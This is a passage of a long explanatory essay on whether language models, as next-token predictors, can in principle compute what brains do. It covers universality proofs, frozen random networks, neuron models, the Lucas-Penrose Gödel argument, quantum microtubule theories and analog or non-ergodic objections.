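The rule E⁺ y → E 1 adds two symbols while the loop deletes one, so the string grows. The new 1 goes right after E, where the number's first digit belongs on the ring. Twelve steps turn 1 1 1⁺ E into 0 0 0 E 1, which is 1000 when read around the ring from E.

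A universal system only occasionally needs a rule that produces two symbols, when the machine runs off the end of its tape. Of the 1857 rules, 14 produce two symbols and the rest produce one. A language model can vary the length of its output because it generates tokens until it generates a special one that means "stop". The loop discards that token and adds the others to the string. The window must stay in place until the model has finished, since the second symbol also depends on the symbol at the front.

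### A table and an untrained network

The rule E⁺ y → E 1 involves four symbols, two in the window and two in the output, and no rule in the universal system involves more. Schuurmans and colleagues point out that a 4-gram model can therefore run any program. An n-gram model is a table that predicts the next token from the few tokens before it, and a 4-gram model uses at most three. Such tables are decades older than transformers. A table compiled from ordinary English text would not contain the right rules, but if someone filled them in, it would be as universal as Llama 4 with its prompt.

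The 2024 paper ends with an "admittedly extreme" conjecture that a language model with random weights is almost certainly a universal computer before any training. Lewandowski and colleagues tested this by giving small networks random weights and freezing them. An untrained network can't follow a written prompt, so they replaced the prompt with a trained encoder and decoder. The encoder turned each of the 249 symbols into a list of numbers for the frozen network to process, and the decoder turned the network's output back into symbols. They adjusted only the encoder and decoder until the frozen network gave the right output for all 1857 rules.

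The experiments used three designs: an attention network like those inside transformers, a recurrent network, and a network that adjusts some of its own weights as it reads. Each design was trained from 30 random starts. With 64 numbers per symbol, every run succeeded, so the result is not specific to transformers. Some runs needed only about 1000 rounds of training for the code.

### How much work the code does

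The random weights contain no information about Neary and Woods's machine, so the code must have supplied the rules. The code is large enough to hold them, with 64 numbers for each of 249 symbols, or about 16,000 numbers in total. A table of 1857 rules, each with one or two outputs from an alphabet of 249, takes at most about 15,000 bits, which is less than one bit per number. The rules actually need far fewer bits, since a short procedure generates the entire list from a table with 30 entries.

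*Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (Zhong and Andreas, 2024) helps separate the two contributions. Zhong and Andreas also froze transformers with random weights, and trained only the layers that turn tokens into lists of numbers and the final list back into a prediction. With 1,024 numbers per token, these networks scored 100 percent on four tasks, including adding ten-digit numbers. Zhong and Andreas then tried a smaller network on a table that assigned a random number to each pair of numbers from 1 to 512. A random table has no pattern to learn, so the trained layers had to store all of it. The network reproduced 4.5 percent of the table, compared with 80.5 percent for a fully trained network of the same size. It stored about 0.4 bits per trained parameter, while the fully trained network stored about 2.9.

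A learned code is therefore poorly suited to storing an arbitrary table. Much of the success with the 1857 rules probably comes from how regular they are, though Lewandowski and colleagues did not test a random list of the same length.

The code alone can't produce the right output, however, because the encoder handles one symbol at a time and the output depends on two. Only the frozen network combines the two symbols, and it has to mix them in a rich enough way that some code makes every rule come out right. So the network provides a general-purpose way of combining two inputs, and the people training the code provide the program. Calling the whole system "untrained" isn't quite accurate, since its encoder and decoder were trained on the complete list of rules.

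Llama 4 did not contain the program either, because the rules were in its prompt. But the model could follow these written rules without any change to its weights. Lewandowski and colleagues call this difference programmability.

### Universality is common

Many other systems are universal, including some that nobody designed to compute. Gwern.net's *‘computability’ directory* lists a 2022 paper showing that Python's type hints, the notes programmers add to say what kind of data a piece of code expects, are Turing-complete. Schuurmans at first planned to have a language model simulate Rule 110, a row of cells that are each on or off. Each cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours, so a table with eight entries describes the whole system. Rule 110 can also imitate any Turing machine, but it needs an endless repeating pattern as its starting row, so Schuurmans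 chose another machine.

None of these systems is intelligent in any ordinary sense, and universal systems can differ enormously in what they do well. Zhong and Andreas also trained their frozen random transformers to write children's stories. The best one's predictions of the next token were about as uncertain as a choice among 14 equally likely tokens, compared with about 4 for a fully trained network. Its sentences were mostly grammatical but made little sense, such as "Max saw a loud noise coming from the tower."

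Lewandowski and colleagues go further. Other researchers have reported that language models fail at planning, logic and mathematical reasoning, but they argue that such failures cannot show inherent computational limits, because some prompt would produce the right behaviour and the testers merely failed to find it. This is correct if memory is unlimited. But the same argument applies to a 4-gram table that fails a logic test, since some starting string would make it pass. Because the argument applies to every universal system, it can't be used to judge how good any one of them is.

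The proof supports the second premise of the argument about brains, as long as the string can grow without limit. But a 4-gram table with the right 1857 rules also satisfies that premise, and for it to imitate a person, the starting string would have to contain everything particular to that person. People value a trained model for what it can do without being given a program, which depends on what it has learned, perhaps from step-by-step examples.

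## Whether neurons and tokens are comparable units

When told that a language model can run any program, people often object that it is still "just predicting the next token", which sounds too simple to amount to thinking. The parity argument is the reply that a brain, in the same sense, is just firing neurons. Both descriptions are true, but we can't learn much from either about what the whole system can compute, because that depends on how the simple parts work together.

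*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses the term "Redescription Fallacy" for concluding that a system lacks an ability just because its low-level operations sound too simple. A piano is a collection of hammers striking strings, but it doesn't follow that a piano can't produce harmony. The objection that language models only predict tokens also needs evidence that no such system could do the thing in question. A proof that a network of a certain size can't do a certain calculation would provide that evidence, so parity between brains and language models doesn't answer every objection.

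In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) argue that a language model is a question answerer as well as a token predictor, because developers optimize it for both. A model predicts tokens by doing arithmetic, so one could equally say that it just crunches numbers and doesn't deal with words at all. They say nobody describes it that way because developers optimized the network to predict words, and the same reasoning applies when developers then optimize it to answer questions and give advice. They compare it to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers redesigned it for children.

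That argument depends on the later training, so it doesn't apply to a model that has only had pretraining, but another of their arguments does. Suppose one model answers questions about baseball and another gives baking advice. Both predict tokens, so token prediction can't explain why only one of them gives good instructions for whisking an egg.

### What shaped a system and what it does

In the 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, Scott Alexander argues that the "just a predictor" objection confuses the process that shaped a system with what the system now does. Evolution shaped humans to survive and reproduce. The genome can't encode a person's native language or a particular mother's face. It could in theory encode skills such as walking, but it is too small for that to be worthwhile. Evolution therefore gave brains ways to learn, and Alexander thinks the most powerful is predicting the next piece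 of sensory input. This learning produces knowledge and habits, such as carrying the one when adding. For a language model, an AI company takes the place of evolution, and next-token prediction takes the place of sensory prediction.

Alexander argues that a network trained to predict tokens need not work by looking up which token usually follows which, just as a person doing a sum isn't thinking about reproduction, even though evolution selected brains for reproduction.

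Alexander's example is how Claude decides where to end a line in text of fixed width. The line break is itself a token, so this is literally next-token prediction. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) traced the process in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one of their prompts, lines can be up to 50 characters long, and the last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42. Adding a space and "tin" would make 46, which fits, but a space and "aluminum" would make 51, so the model has to start a new line. It can't see the page and receives only a list of numbers that stand for tokens.

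The network adds up the lengths of the tokens to track how many characters the line has so far. It estimates the space left by comparing this count with the length of earlier lines, then checks whether the next word will fit. It stores the character count as a position along a curve that twists through six dimensions. Using a separate dimension for each of 150 possible counts would take up too much room, and a straight line would not keep the counts distinct enough. To compare the count with the line width, parts of the network called attention heads rotate the curve for one until it lines up with the curve for the other.

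Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the model uses this curve. When they deleted that part of the signal, predictions got much worse only where the next token was a line break. When they replaced the pattern for 42 characters with the average pattern for another count, they could change whether the model broke the line. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports a similar curve in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, so the method is not unique to Claude.

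This is good evidence that a network trained on next tokens can contain more than statistics about which token follows which, but it concerns one narrow skill that even tiny models have.

A simple training goal doesn't limit what a network could compute, but it can limit what the network learns, and Alexander's argument doesn't rule this out. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) describes a planning task on which models fail because of how they learn to predict, not because of the transformer design. During training, the network always receives the correct answer up to the current token. It can use this to learn easy tricks for the later steps and never learn the hard first step.

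### Neurons as logic

In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), McCulloch and Pitts gave a mathematical form to the idea that simple neurons can be powerful in combination. They assumed that a neuron either fires or doesn't, that it fires when enough of its inputs are active at once, and that a single active inhibitory input prevents it from firing. They also assumed that every signal takes one time step to pass from one neuron to the next and that the connections never change.

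Suppose every neuron needs two active inputs to fire. Then we can build the basic operations of logic:

- For "A and B", run one connection to the neuron from A and one from B.
- For "A or B", run two connections from each.
- For "A and not B", run two connections from A and an inhibitory one from B.

No single neuron of this kind can compute "A or B but not both". It needs at least two connections from A to fire for A alone, and at least two from B to fire for B alone. When both are active, it gets at least four inputs, so it fires when it shouldn't. A network of three neurons can compute it, however. One fires for "A and not B", another for "B and not A", and the third fires if either of those does. Adding two binary digits uses the same function, because the sum digit is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The carry is 1 when both are.

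McCulloch and Pitts used the same method to explain why a cold object that touches the skin for a moment can feel hot. In their network, the neuron for the sensation of heat fires if the heat receptor fires, or if the cold receptor fires once and then stops. The neuron for the sensation of cold fires only if the cold receptor fires twice in a row. They noted that other networks could produce the same illusion.

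McCulloch and Pitts stated, without proof, that their networks of neurons could compute anything a Turing machine can if they had a tape, and that without one they could compute less. Piccinini (2004), in *The First Computational Theory of Mind and Brain*, shows that people often wrongly credit them with proving that such networks can compute anything a Turing machine can. Stephen Kleene later proved that the networks alone are equivalent to finite automata, machines with a fixed number of states and no tape. Similarly, a language model with a fixed network needs a text that can keep growing to compute everything a Turing machine can.

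Real neurons are much more complicated than the units in the 1943 framework. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), the historian of science Matthew Cobb calls that framework "complete rubbish" as a description of nervous systems. His criticism is fair, but the parity argument depends only on the mathematical point that enough very simple parts can compute any logical function.

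### Whether brains learn by predicting

Alexander also makes the stronger claim that brains and language models learn in nearly the same way. The claim comes from predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input, compares the prediction with what arrives, and adjusts itself to reduce the error. Pretraining does something similar with tokens. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, its error is −log p, and training changes the weights to reduce this error. The error is about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01.

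Alexander writes that neuroscientists increasingly regard predictive coding, another name for this theory, as a key principle of how the brain is organized. The post cites a Wikipedia definition rather than experiments, and the experimental evidence is mixed. When researchers play a regular series of tones and slip in a different one, the brain produces a distinct electrical response to the odd tone. The theory predicts this, but part of the response may arise because neurons respond less to a tone after hearing it repeatedly. The brain also responds when an expected tone is missing, which this weakening explains less well.

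Such results suggest that brains make predictions. They don't show that prediction error drives most of what a brain learns, or that one principle covers perception, action and thought. The cognitive scientists Piotr Litwin and Marcin Miłkowski dispute that broader claim, arguing that the theory is a loose collection of models that researchers have seldom tested.

The parity argument would hold even if predictive processing turned out to be wrong. Evolution would still have shaped brains for something other than arithmetic, and neurons would still be simple compared with what they do together. Alexander would have to give up only the claim that the two kinds of system learn alike.

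### What a token corresponds to

"Only tokens" and "only neurons" are not quite parallel. A neuron is a working part of the brain, while a token is what a network reads or writes. Once written, a token also serves as an entry in the model's memory. When a model adds two numbers and answers "42", the digits are tokens, but the network's artificial neurons, or units, do the adding.

The closest counterpart to a neuron is a unit in the artificial neural network. A token is more like a word that someone says or hears, or a single sample of sensory input. Saying that a model only produces one token after another is therefore like saying that a person only says one word after another, which is true of everyone who talks but doesn't explain how they choose their words.

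Some experiments support comparing neurons with the units of artificial networks. *Deep neural networks explain spiking activity in auditory cortex* compared neurons in squirrel monkeys' auditory cortex with networks trained to recognize speech. The networks' activity predicted when the neurons would fire, in time windows as short as 20 milliseconds. An article in The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a similar match between monkeys' brains and networks that recognize images, although nobody had designed those networks to work like a brain. Researchers get these matches by fitting a formula that relates the activity of many units to the recordings, so the matches don't show that any one unit does the job of any one neuron.

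Gurnee and colleagues similarly compare the ten features in Claude that track character count to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. Each feature responds to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, and the ranges overlap. The ranges also get wider as the counts get larger, as they do when animals perceive numbers.

The brain has to work out from sensory samples, such as light reaching the eye, that there is a chair, whereas a text model gets the word "chair". *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) points out that people's understanding of the world is already a highly compressed version of it, and that a model trained on their writing learns this version rather than the world itself. Parity does not solve the problem of grounding, which is whether words alone can connect a model to actual chairs.

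### One neuron, many units

A biological neuron is also more complex than an artificial unit. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021), in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, measured the difference using a detailed computer simulation of one pyramidal cell, a common type of neuron in the cortex. They recorded the simulated cell's output, to the millisecond, for many patterns of input, then trained artificial networks of different sizes to reproduce it. A good imitation took five to eight layers, according to *Dendrites and Efficiency* (2023), and about 600 to 900 artificial units, according to *In the Spotlight* from ELSC, the brain research centre at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem.

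Much of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, molecules at the connections between neurons. Their effect depends on the voltage around them, so several inputs arriving close together can have a greater effect than the sum of their separate effects. *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023), a longer account of the work, reports that a network with one hidden layer was enough when the cell had only a simpler type of receptor. The cell kept its full branching shape and its other electrical properties, so these were not the main cause of the difficulty.

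Later work has found more complexity in some places and less in others. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that artificial networks imitate human neurons less accurately than rat neurons, partly because the human cells have larger and more complex branches. Some branches can compute "A or B but not both", which takes three of McCulloch and Pitts's neurons. *Dendrites and Efficiency* explains that these branches respond most strongly to input just at their threshold and more weakly to larger input, so one input can trigger them while two together do not.

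However, the number of layers needed to imitate a neuron depends partly on the kind of artificial unit used. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) introduced an artificial neuron with internal memories that fade slowly. It matched the same simulated cell with fewer than ten thousand adjustable parameters, while the 2021 network needed millions.

If all 86 billion neurons in the brain needed 600 to 900 units each, imitating them would take between 52 and 77 trillion units. This estimate is probably too high, since most of the brain's neurons are small, simple cells in the cerebellum. ELSC also notes that no one yet knows how much of a neuron's computing ability the brain uses.

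These results rule out counting one artificial unit as one neuron, but they don't show that networks of such units can't do what neurons do. Ordinary units did imitate the cell, which is some evidence that such networks can. This evidence is limited because the cell was itself a computer simulation, so its behavior was computable from the start, and the experiment couldn't have revealed anything in a living neuron that the simulation leaves out.

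### Chemistry, time and learning on the job

Critics also point to features of brains that have no obvious counterpart in a language model, such as their chemistry. Neuromodulators are molecules that spread through whole regions of the brain and change how those regions behave for seconds or minutes. The neurobiologist Mac Shine told Quanta Magazine that "you would have no idea where to put that in a neural network". Srikanth Ramaswamy, who runs a neural circuits lab at Newcastle University, thinks programmers can represent what such molecules do without any chemistry. His team has theorized that giving networks the kind of information neuromodulators carry would help them keep learning as a brain does. This reply assumes that what matters about a molecule is its effect on signals, but the neuroscientist Anil Seth denies that a brain's function can be separated from its material in this way.

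Cobb objects that neurons use graded signals as well as all-or-none ones. For example, a maggot has a neuron that fires faster the more its body stretches, so the firing rate carries how much it has stretched. Graded signals are a problem for McCulloch and Pitts's neurons, but less of one for modern networks, whose units pass on graded numbers. Piccinini similarly argues in a later paper, *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, that the brain is not a digital computer and lacks the separate memory and system of addresses that such a computer needs to run stored programs. But Piccinini also classes the representations inside language models as continuous and nondigital. And a digital computer can closely imitate a system that isn't digital, as weather simulations do.

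Timing is harder to match. A brain stays active even when nothing is happening around it, while a transformer does nothing between forward passes. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* describes transformers as lacking internal dynamics and the ability to tell time. In principle, one could run the model at regular intervals, give it a token for the time, and let it produce a token that means "do nothing". The loop would then continue without outside prompts, though whether it could keep up with a brain would depend on how fast it ran.

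Brains also learn as they act, whereas a model's weights stay fixed after training (Lin, 2026, *Six misconceptions about large language models*). McCulloch and Pitts faced the same difficulty because they assumed that connections never change. They proved that a loop of neurons with fixed connections can replace a connection that learns. Once the right event starts the loop, it keeps firing and lets later signals through, so the network stores the lesson in its activity instead of its wiring. Tokens can play the same role in a language model. If someone tells the model that the new door code is 4471, later passes can use the code although no weight has changed.

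McCulloch and Pitts warned that this formal equivalence did not explain real learning, which can survive sleep and even a coma. The door code lasts only while it is in the context window, unless another program stores it and puts it back.

Finally, an animal influences what it senses next. A baby who turns its head changes what it sees, but a model's predictions during pretraining don't change the text it is given. The difference is smaller when the model is in use. It then reads its own earlier tokens, and Lin describes products that turn its output into actions, such as a database search, and give it the results. *Predictive Minds* (2023) compares language models with active inference, a theory in which organisms act partly to make their predictions come true. It concludes that the models fit the theory fairly well but lacked a tight loop between acting and perceiving the result. Reinforcement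 learning with tools has since tightened that loop, because the model learns from the results of its actions.

### What parity leaves open

The objection that a pocket calculator "only" switches transistors is as bad as the objection that a language model "only" predicts the next token, but nobody concludes that a calculator can do everything a brain does. One reader made this point in the comments on the Astral Codex Ten post, writing that the argument removes a bad reason for denying that models are intelligent without showing that they are.

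The replies about chemistry, time and learning have a similar limit, because each describes something that a network could include but a particular language model may not. Two systems that learn by prediction could still compute very different things, since what they learn depends on what they have to predict. Claude learned to count the characters in a line because this helped it predict its training text, and few people can do that without counting on purpose. People learn to catch a ball, which predicting line breaks would not teach. Alexander also expects differences of this kind and thinks some may matter.

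Parity also depends on the assumption that an artificial part could imitate what a neuron contributes to thought. Some critics deny this and argue that the brain does something no program can.

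## The view that no program can capture the brain

People who say no program can capture the brain can mean different things. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argue that human mathematicians do something uncomputable. Other critics point out that the brain's signals vary continuously, while a digital computer works with separate symbols. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the brain is an ordinary physical system, but think nobody will ever have a good enough model of it to run on a computer.

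### Gödel's theorem and the human mathematician

Lucas and Penrose start from a theorem about formal systems that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference so exact that a program can print all the system's theorems one after another. Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, is an example. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation.

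For any formal system S that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to write a statement G that is true exactly when S does not prove it. If S proved G, it would also prove that G has a proof in S, which contradicts G. So if S is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is therefore true. One can write G as an ordinary claim about arithmetic, that a particular equation has no whole-number solutions.

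Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used this theorem to argue that the mind is not a machine. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, reconstructs the argument in four steps:

1. A machine follows a finite list of rules, so the statements of arithmetic that it produces as true are the theorems of some formal system S.
2. A machine that matched the mind would have to be able to produce truths of arithmetic.
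3. S must be consistent, because an inconsistent system proves every statement and would be useless as a model of a mind. By Gödel's theorem, the machine then cannot produce G.
4. A person can follow Gödel's proof and see that G is true, so the mind can do something that the machine cannot.

Adding G to the machine's axioms doesn't help, because the new system has a Gödel sentence of its own, and Lucas can repeat the argument.

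### Whether people can know that they are consistent

Most logicians reject this argument, usually because of step 4. Gödel's proof shows only that G is true *if S is consistent*, and S can prove that conditional too. To prove more than S can, a person has to know that S is consistent. That may be reasonable for Peano arithmetic. But if S matches the person's mind, it contains everything the person can prove, so the person would have to know that their own reasoning never leads to a contradiction. Gödel's second theorem makes this harder, because a consistent system of this kind cannot prove the formula that expresses its own consistency.

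Careful thinkers have been wrong about whether a formal system is consistent. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, built a system that turned out to be inconsistent. Krajewski's other example is a set theory called NF, whose consistency he still considered an open question in 2020. Even by looking at NF from the outside, no one could tell whether its Gödel sentence was true.

Lucas answered that human contradictions are only mistakes, which people correct when they notice them. He argued that an inconsistent machine could prove any statement, while people don't believe every statement. But a contradiction can stay hidden for a long time, like a bug in a large program that works well in ordinary use. Paul Benacerraf added that the system behind human reasoning might be too complicated for anyone to write down its Gödel sentence.

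The argument also assumes that a machine does nothing but recite theorems. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* quotes Daniel Dennett's objection that people do more than this, since they also joke, make slips of the tongue and contradict themselves. A language model does more than recite theorems too. It gives some probability to false statements as well as true ones, so its possible outputs do not form a consistent system.

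Gödel himself was more cautious. In a 1951 lecture he argued that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems that nobody can solve. In 1972 he told the logician Hao Wang that a machine equivalent to mathematical intuition might exist and that people might discover it by experiment. But they could never prove that it was equivalent or that all its theorems were correct. A trained neural network could be such a machine, since people find out what it can do mostly by testing it.

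### Penrose's second argument

Penrose's book *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) contains a further argument, which Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, found more interesting than the familiar one, although most critics had ignored it. In outline, it goes as follows:

1. Suppose that some formal system F captures all of a mathematician's reasoning.
2. She knows that her reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths. So F must be sound, and so must F′, which is F plus the assumption that she is F.
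3. She therefore knows that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. F′ cannot prove its own Gödel sentence.
5. But on the supposition in step 1, she reasons just as F′ does, so F′ would have to be able to prove it. This is a contradiction, so no formal system captures her reasoning.

The weak point is again what she claims to know about herself, in this case that she is sound (step 2). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chalmers argues that this claim leads to a contradiction. The history of mathematics also provides evidence against it. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colors are enough for any map, and Percy Heawood found the error 11 years later. Penrose replied that such mistakes are correctable and that only "unassailable" truths count, but the computer scientist Drew McDermott found the notion of unassailable truth too vague.

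*Shadows of the Mind* also draws a more limited conclusion, that human mathematicians do not reach the truth by a "knowably sound" argument, as quoted in *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020). Under this conclusion, they could still be using a sound computation that nobody can know is sound, which is close to the possibility that Gödel described to Wang.

Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, also questions whether machines have the blind spot that Lucas described. He agrees that Peano arithmetic cannot prove the single formula "no number x encodes a proof of 0 = 1". But a program can take any particular proof and construct a second proof that the first does not end in 0 = 1, and Peano arithmetic can prove that this program always works. Artemov argues that this is what the mathematician David Hilbert originally meant by a proof of consistency,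 and that the formula is a stronger claim because its "no number" also covers non-standard numbers, which fit the axioms but don't encode any real proof.

Whether this refutes Lucas depends on what counts as a proof of consistency. Artemov acknowledges that a trick program can pass the same formal test, even though it would fail to flag a real proof of 0 = 1, and rules it out by an informal judgment about which proofs are genuine. The system still cannot prove G. The standard reply to Lucas doesn't depend on any of this, because it concerns only how a person knows that S is consistent.

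The Lucas-Penrose argument bears on the existence question because it denies that any Turing machine could do what a brain does. But even if the argument were sound, it would apply to an idealized mathematician who can go on proving theorems forever. The philosopher Boyer objected in 1983 that everything a real person produces is finite, so a machine could store it. Lucas replied that what matters is what a living person could still do, not what they end up doing. A table with an entry for every possible lifetime of input addresses this reply, because it also covers situations the person never faces.

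### Quantum events inside neurons

If human understanding is uncomputable, something in the brain must be uncomputable too. Penrose looks for it in physics that nobody has yet worked out. He and the anesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff proposed the theory of orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR. According to this theory, microtubules, the tiny protein tubes that form part of a cell's skeleton, hold quantum states in which several possibilities exist at once, until an effect of gravity makes each state collapse into one of them. Penrose thinks that no program can compute the outcome of this collapse. He needs that assumption because an ordinary quantum computer can compute only the functions that a Turing machine can.

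Such quantum states stop behaving in a quantum way when surrounding particles disturb them, a process called decoherence. Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated that decoherence in the brain would take between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹³ seconds. The processes involved in thinking take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second, at least ten billion times longer.

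Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules*, disputed Tegmark's assumptions and calculated that quantum states in microtubules could last 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. They argued that the states could last a hundredth or even a tenth of a second if a gel of actin, another structural protein, kept the surrounding water ordered. That would be long enough to matter for thought, but it requires several favorable conditions to hold at once in a warm, wet cell.

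Much of the experimental work since then has used anesthetics, because if consciousness depends on microtubules, drugs that remove consciousness should act on microtubules. In *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave rats a drug that stabilizes microtubules. Under the anesthetic isoflurane, these rats took longer to lose the reflex that turns them back onto their feet. *Quantum theories of consciousness*, a critical review, reports that another group broadly replicated the effect with other drugs.

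Other researchers measured how far absorbed energy spreads through microtubules in solution. In the experiment, described in *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning*, the energy normally spread about 6.6 nanometers, but only 5.6 nanometers with the anesthetic etomidate and 5.8 with the anesthetic isoflurane.

*A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported* (Wiest, 2025) takes such findings as support for Orch OR and also cites evidence of a large-scale quantum state in the living human brain. Wiest was one of the researchers on the rat study. But microtubules also have ordinary functions in neurons, such as transporting materials, so a drug that stabilizes them could affect anesthesia without any quantum computation. Orch OR also predicts that stronger anesthetics should dampen the quantum signals more,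 and *Quantum theories of consciousness* found this correlation only in computer modelling.

*Quantum in Biology, Quantum for Biology, and Biology for Quantum* (2026) describes microtubules as an interesting but unresolved case, and calls the claim that they carry out quantum computation on the scale of thought "speculative and controversial". *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* is more sympathetic to the theory and argues that researchers should now measure quantum coherence in microtubules directly.

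Even a clear success in such experiments would show only that quantum states in microtubules affect consciousness, not that the brain is uncomputable, because a quantum process can still be computable. The belief that this process is uncomputable rests mainly on the argument from Gödel's theorem.

### Weights with infinitely many digits

Another objection, which requires no new physics, is based on the brain being at least partly analog. Some of its quantities, such as voltages and chemical concentrations, can vary continuously, whereas a digital computer stores every number with a limited number of digits.

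In theory this difference can matter a great deal. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag (1994), in *Analog Computation via Neural Networks*, studied networks whose units feed back into one another. Such networks can compute exactly what Turing machines can if every weight is a fraction, and more if the weights can be any real numbers, including those whose decimals never end or repeat.

To see how, list all computer programs in order, and let w be a number between 0 and 1 whose nth decimal digit is 1 if the nth program halts and 0 if it runs forever. Suppose w begins 0.1011. Multiplying by 10 gives 1.011, so the first program halts. Removing the 1 and multiplying by 10 again gives 0.11, so the second runs forever. By repeating this, a network with w as one of its weights could solve the halting problem, which no Turing machine can do. However, all the answers would be in w from the start, so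 the network would not be working any of them out.

This works only if w is exact. If noise changes w by one part in a million, multiplying by 10 six times increases the error to about 1, and the later digits are lost. In *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen (1998) proved that even arbitrarily small amounts of noise reduce such networks to finite automata, which have a fixed number of states and are weaker than Turing machines. This happens because noise blurs nearby values together. If a signal runs from 0 to 1 and noise can shift it by 0.01 either way, it has only about 50 reliably distinguishable levels.

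The brain is noisy. Its signaling molecules move randomly, and a synapse may respond differently to the same input at different times. So the extra power of exact real numbers is no reason to answer no to the existence question. Maass and Orponen's result even gives some support for answering yes to the fixed-model question, since a noisy brain with a limited number of parts would itself be a machine with fixed memory. That machine could still have far more states than any model people could build.

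### Continuous, random and chaotic processes

Seth (2025) makes a broader case in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. He suggests that brains may depend on things that Turing computation leaves out, including continuous quantities, randomness and chaos. His examples include electrical fields, the exact timing of signals, and nitric oxide, a chemical messenger that passes freely through cell membranes. He grants that a digital computer can approximate many such processes, but says it cannot reproduce them exactly.

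Randomness is the easiest of these for a next-token predictor to handle, because the predictor already outputs a set of probabilities. Seth himself says computers can simulate random processes at the level of probabilities, though not each specific outcome. A second copy of the same brain couldn't reproduce each outcome either.

In a chaotic system, very small differences grow quickly. Suppose a simulation starts with an error of one part in 10¹⁵ and the error doubles every hundredth of a second. After 50 doublings, or half a second, the error is as large as the quantity itself, and the simulation no longer follows the original. But noise would also make two identical brains diverge. The simulation has to get the probability of each course of events right, and it can do that despite a small starting error, just as a forecaster can know a region's climate without knowing its weather on a given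 day next year.

Noise would probably swamp any differences in continuous quantities that are too small to simulate. Seth offers no example of behavior that depends on unlimited precision.

Seth also distinguishes two versions of the physical Church-Turing thesis. The modest version says that a Turing machine can compute any function that a physical system computes, while the bold version extends this to anything that a physical system *does*. Seth accepts that the modest version may be true but finds the bold one unconvincing. The argument from universality needs a claim between the two, because its program must get the probabilities of a person's actions nearly right but need not reproduce everything that happens in the body, such as digestion.

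Seth is mainly concerned with consciousness, and the distinction matters more there. One of his arguments draws on "mortal computation", which is computation that can't be separated from the particular hardware that runs it. Ordinary computers use energy to keep every 1 a 1 and every 0 a 0, so that the same program gives the same result on any machine. Seth thinks the brain uses too little energy to work that way. If he is right, copying what a brain does onto a chip may be very hard, and the copy might not be conscious. But its outputs could still match the brain's, so the argument doesn't settle any of the three questions about what a predictor can compute.

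### Averages that mislead

Landgrebe and Smith call themselves strict materialists, and their argument relies only on known physics. They claim that mathematics cannot adequately model complex systems such as a human being, which keep evolving, depend on their context, and constantly exchange energy with their surroundings. They argue that a computer can only run a model, so without an adequate model no amount of computing power will help.

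The formal part of their argument is about ergodicity. For a quantity X that changes over time, it compares two averages:

lim (T → ∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X]

The left side is the average of X along a single history as that history gets longer. The right side, E[X], is the average over all the histories that could have happened. The average roll of a fair die will be close to 3.5 whether one person rolls 6,000 times or 6,000 people each roll once. A process is non-ergodic for X if the long-run average along one history doesn't settle on a value, or can settle on one other than E[X].

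They illustrate this with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a fair coin toss multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average factor is (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05, a gain of 5 percent per round. But a player who wins once and loses once goes from $100 to $150 to $90. The typical factor per round is √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949, a loss of about 5 percent.

After 100 rounds, the average wealth of players who started with $100 is about $13,150, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 cents. Only about 14 percent of players come out ahead. A few enormous winners account for the high average, so it is of little use for predicting any one player's result.

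Landgrebe and Smith apply this to machine learning. Training adjusts a network to make few errors on a sample of data. The usual guarantee that it will also do well on new data assumes that those data come from the same distribution as the sample. They argue that human life is non-ergodic and keeps producing situations from a different distribution, so good results in training don't guarantee good results in those situations.

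This is a problem for machine learning, but it doesn't follow that a program can't model a non-ergodic process. The gamble is easy to model. By their own definition, a process is ergodic or not *for a particular quantity*. Wealth in the gamble is non-ergodic, but the factor that multiplies it each round is ergodic. Someone who watches a single player for long enough will see 1.5 and 0.6 about half the time each, and can then work out the probability of every possible future. A next-token predictor trained on the sequence of factors would learn the same probabilities.

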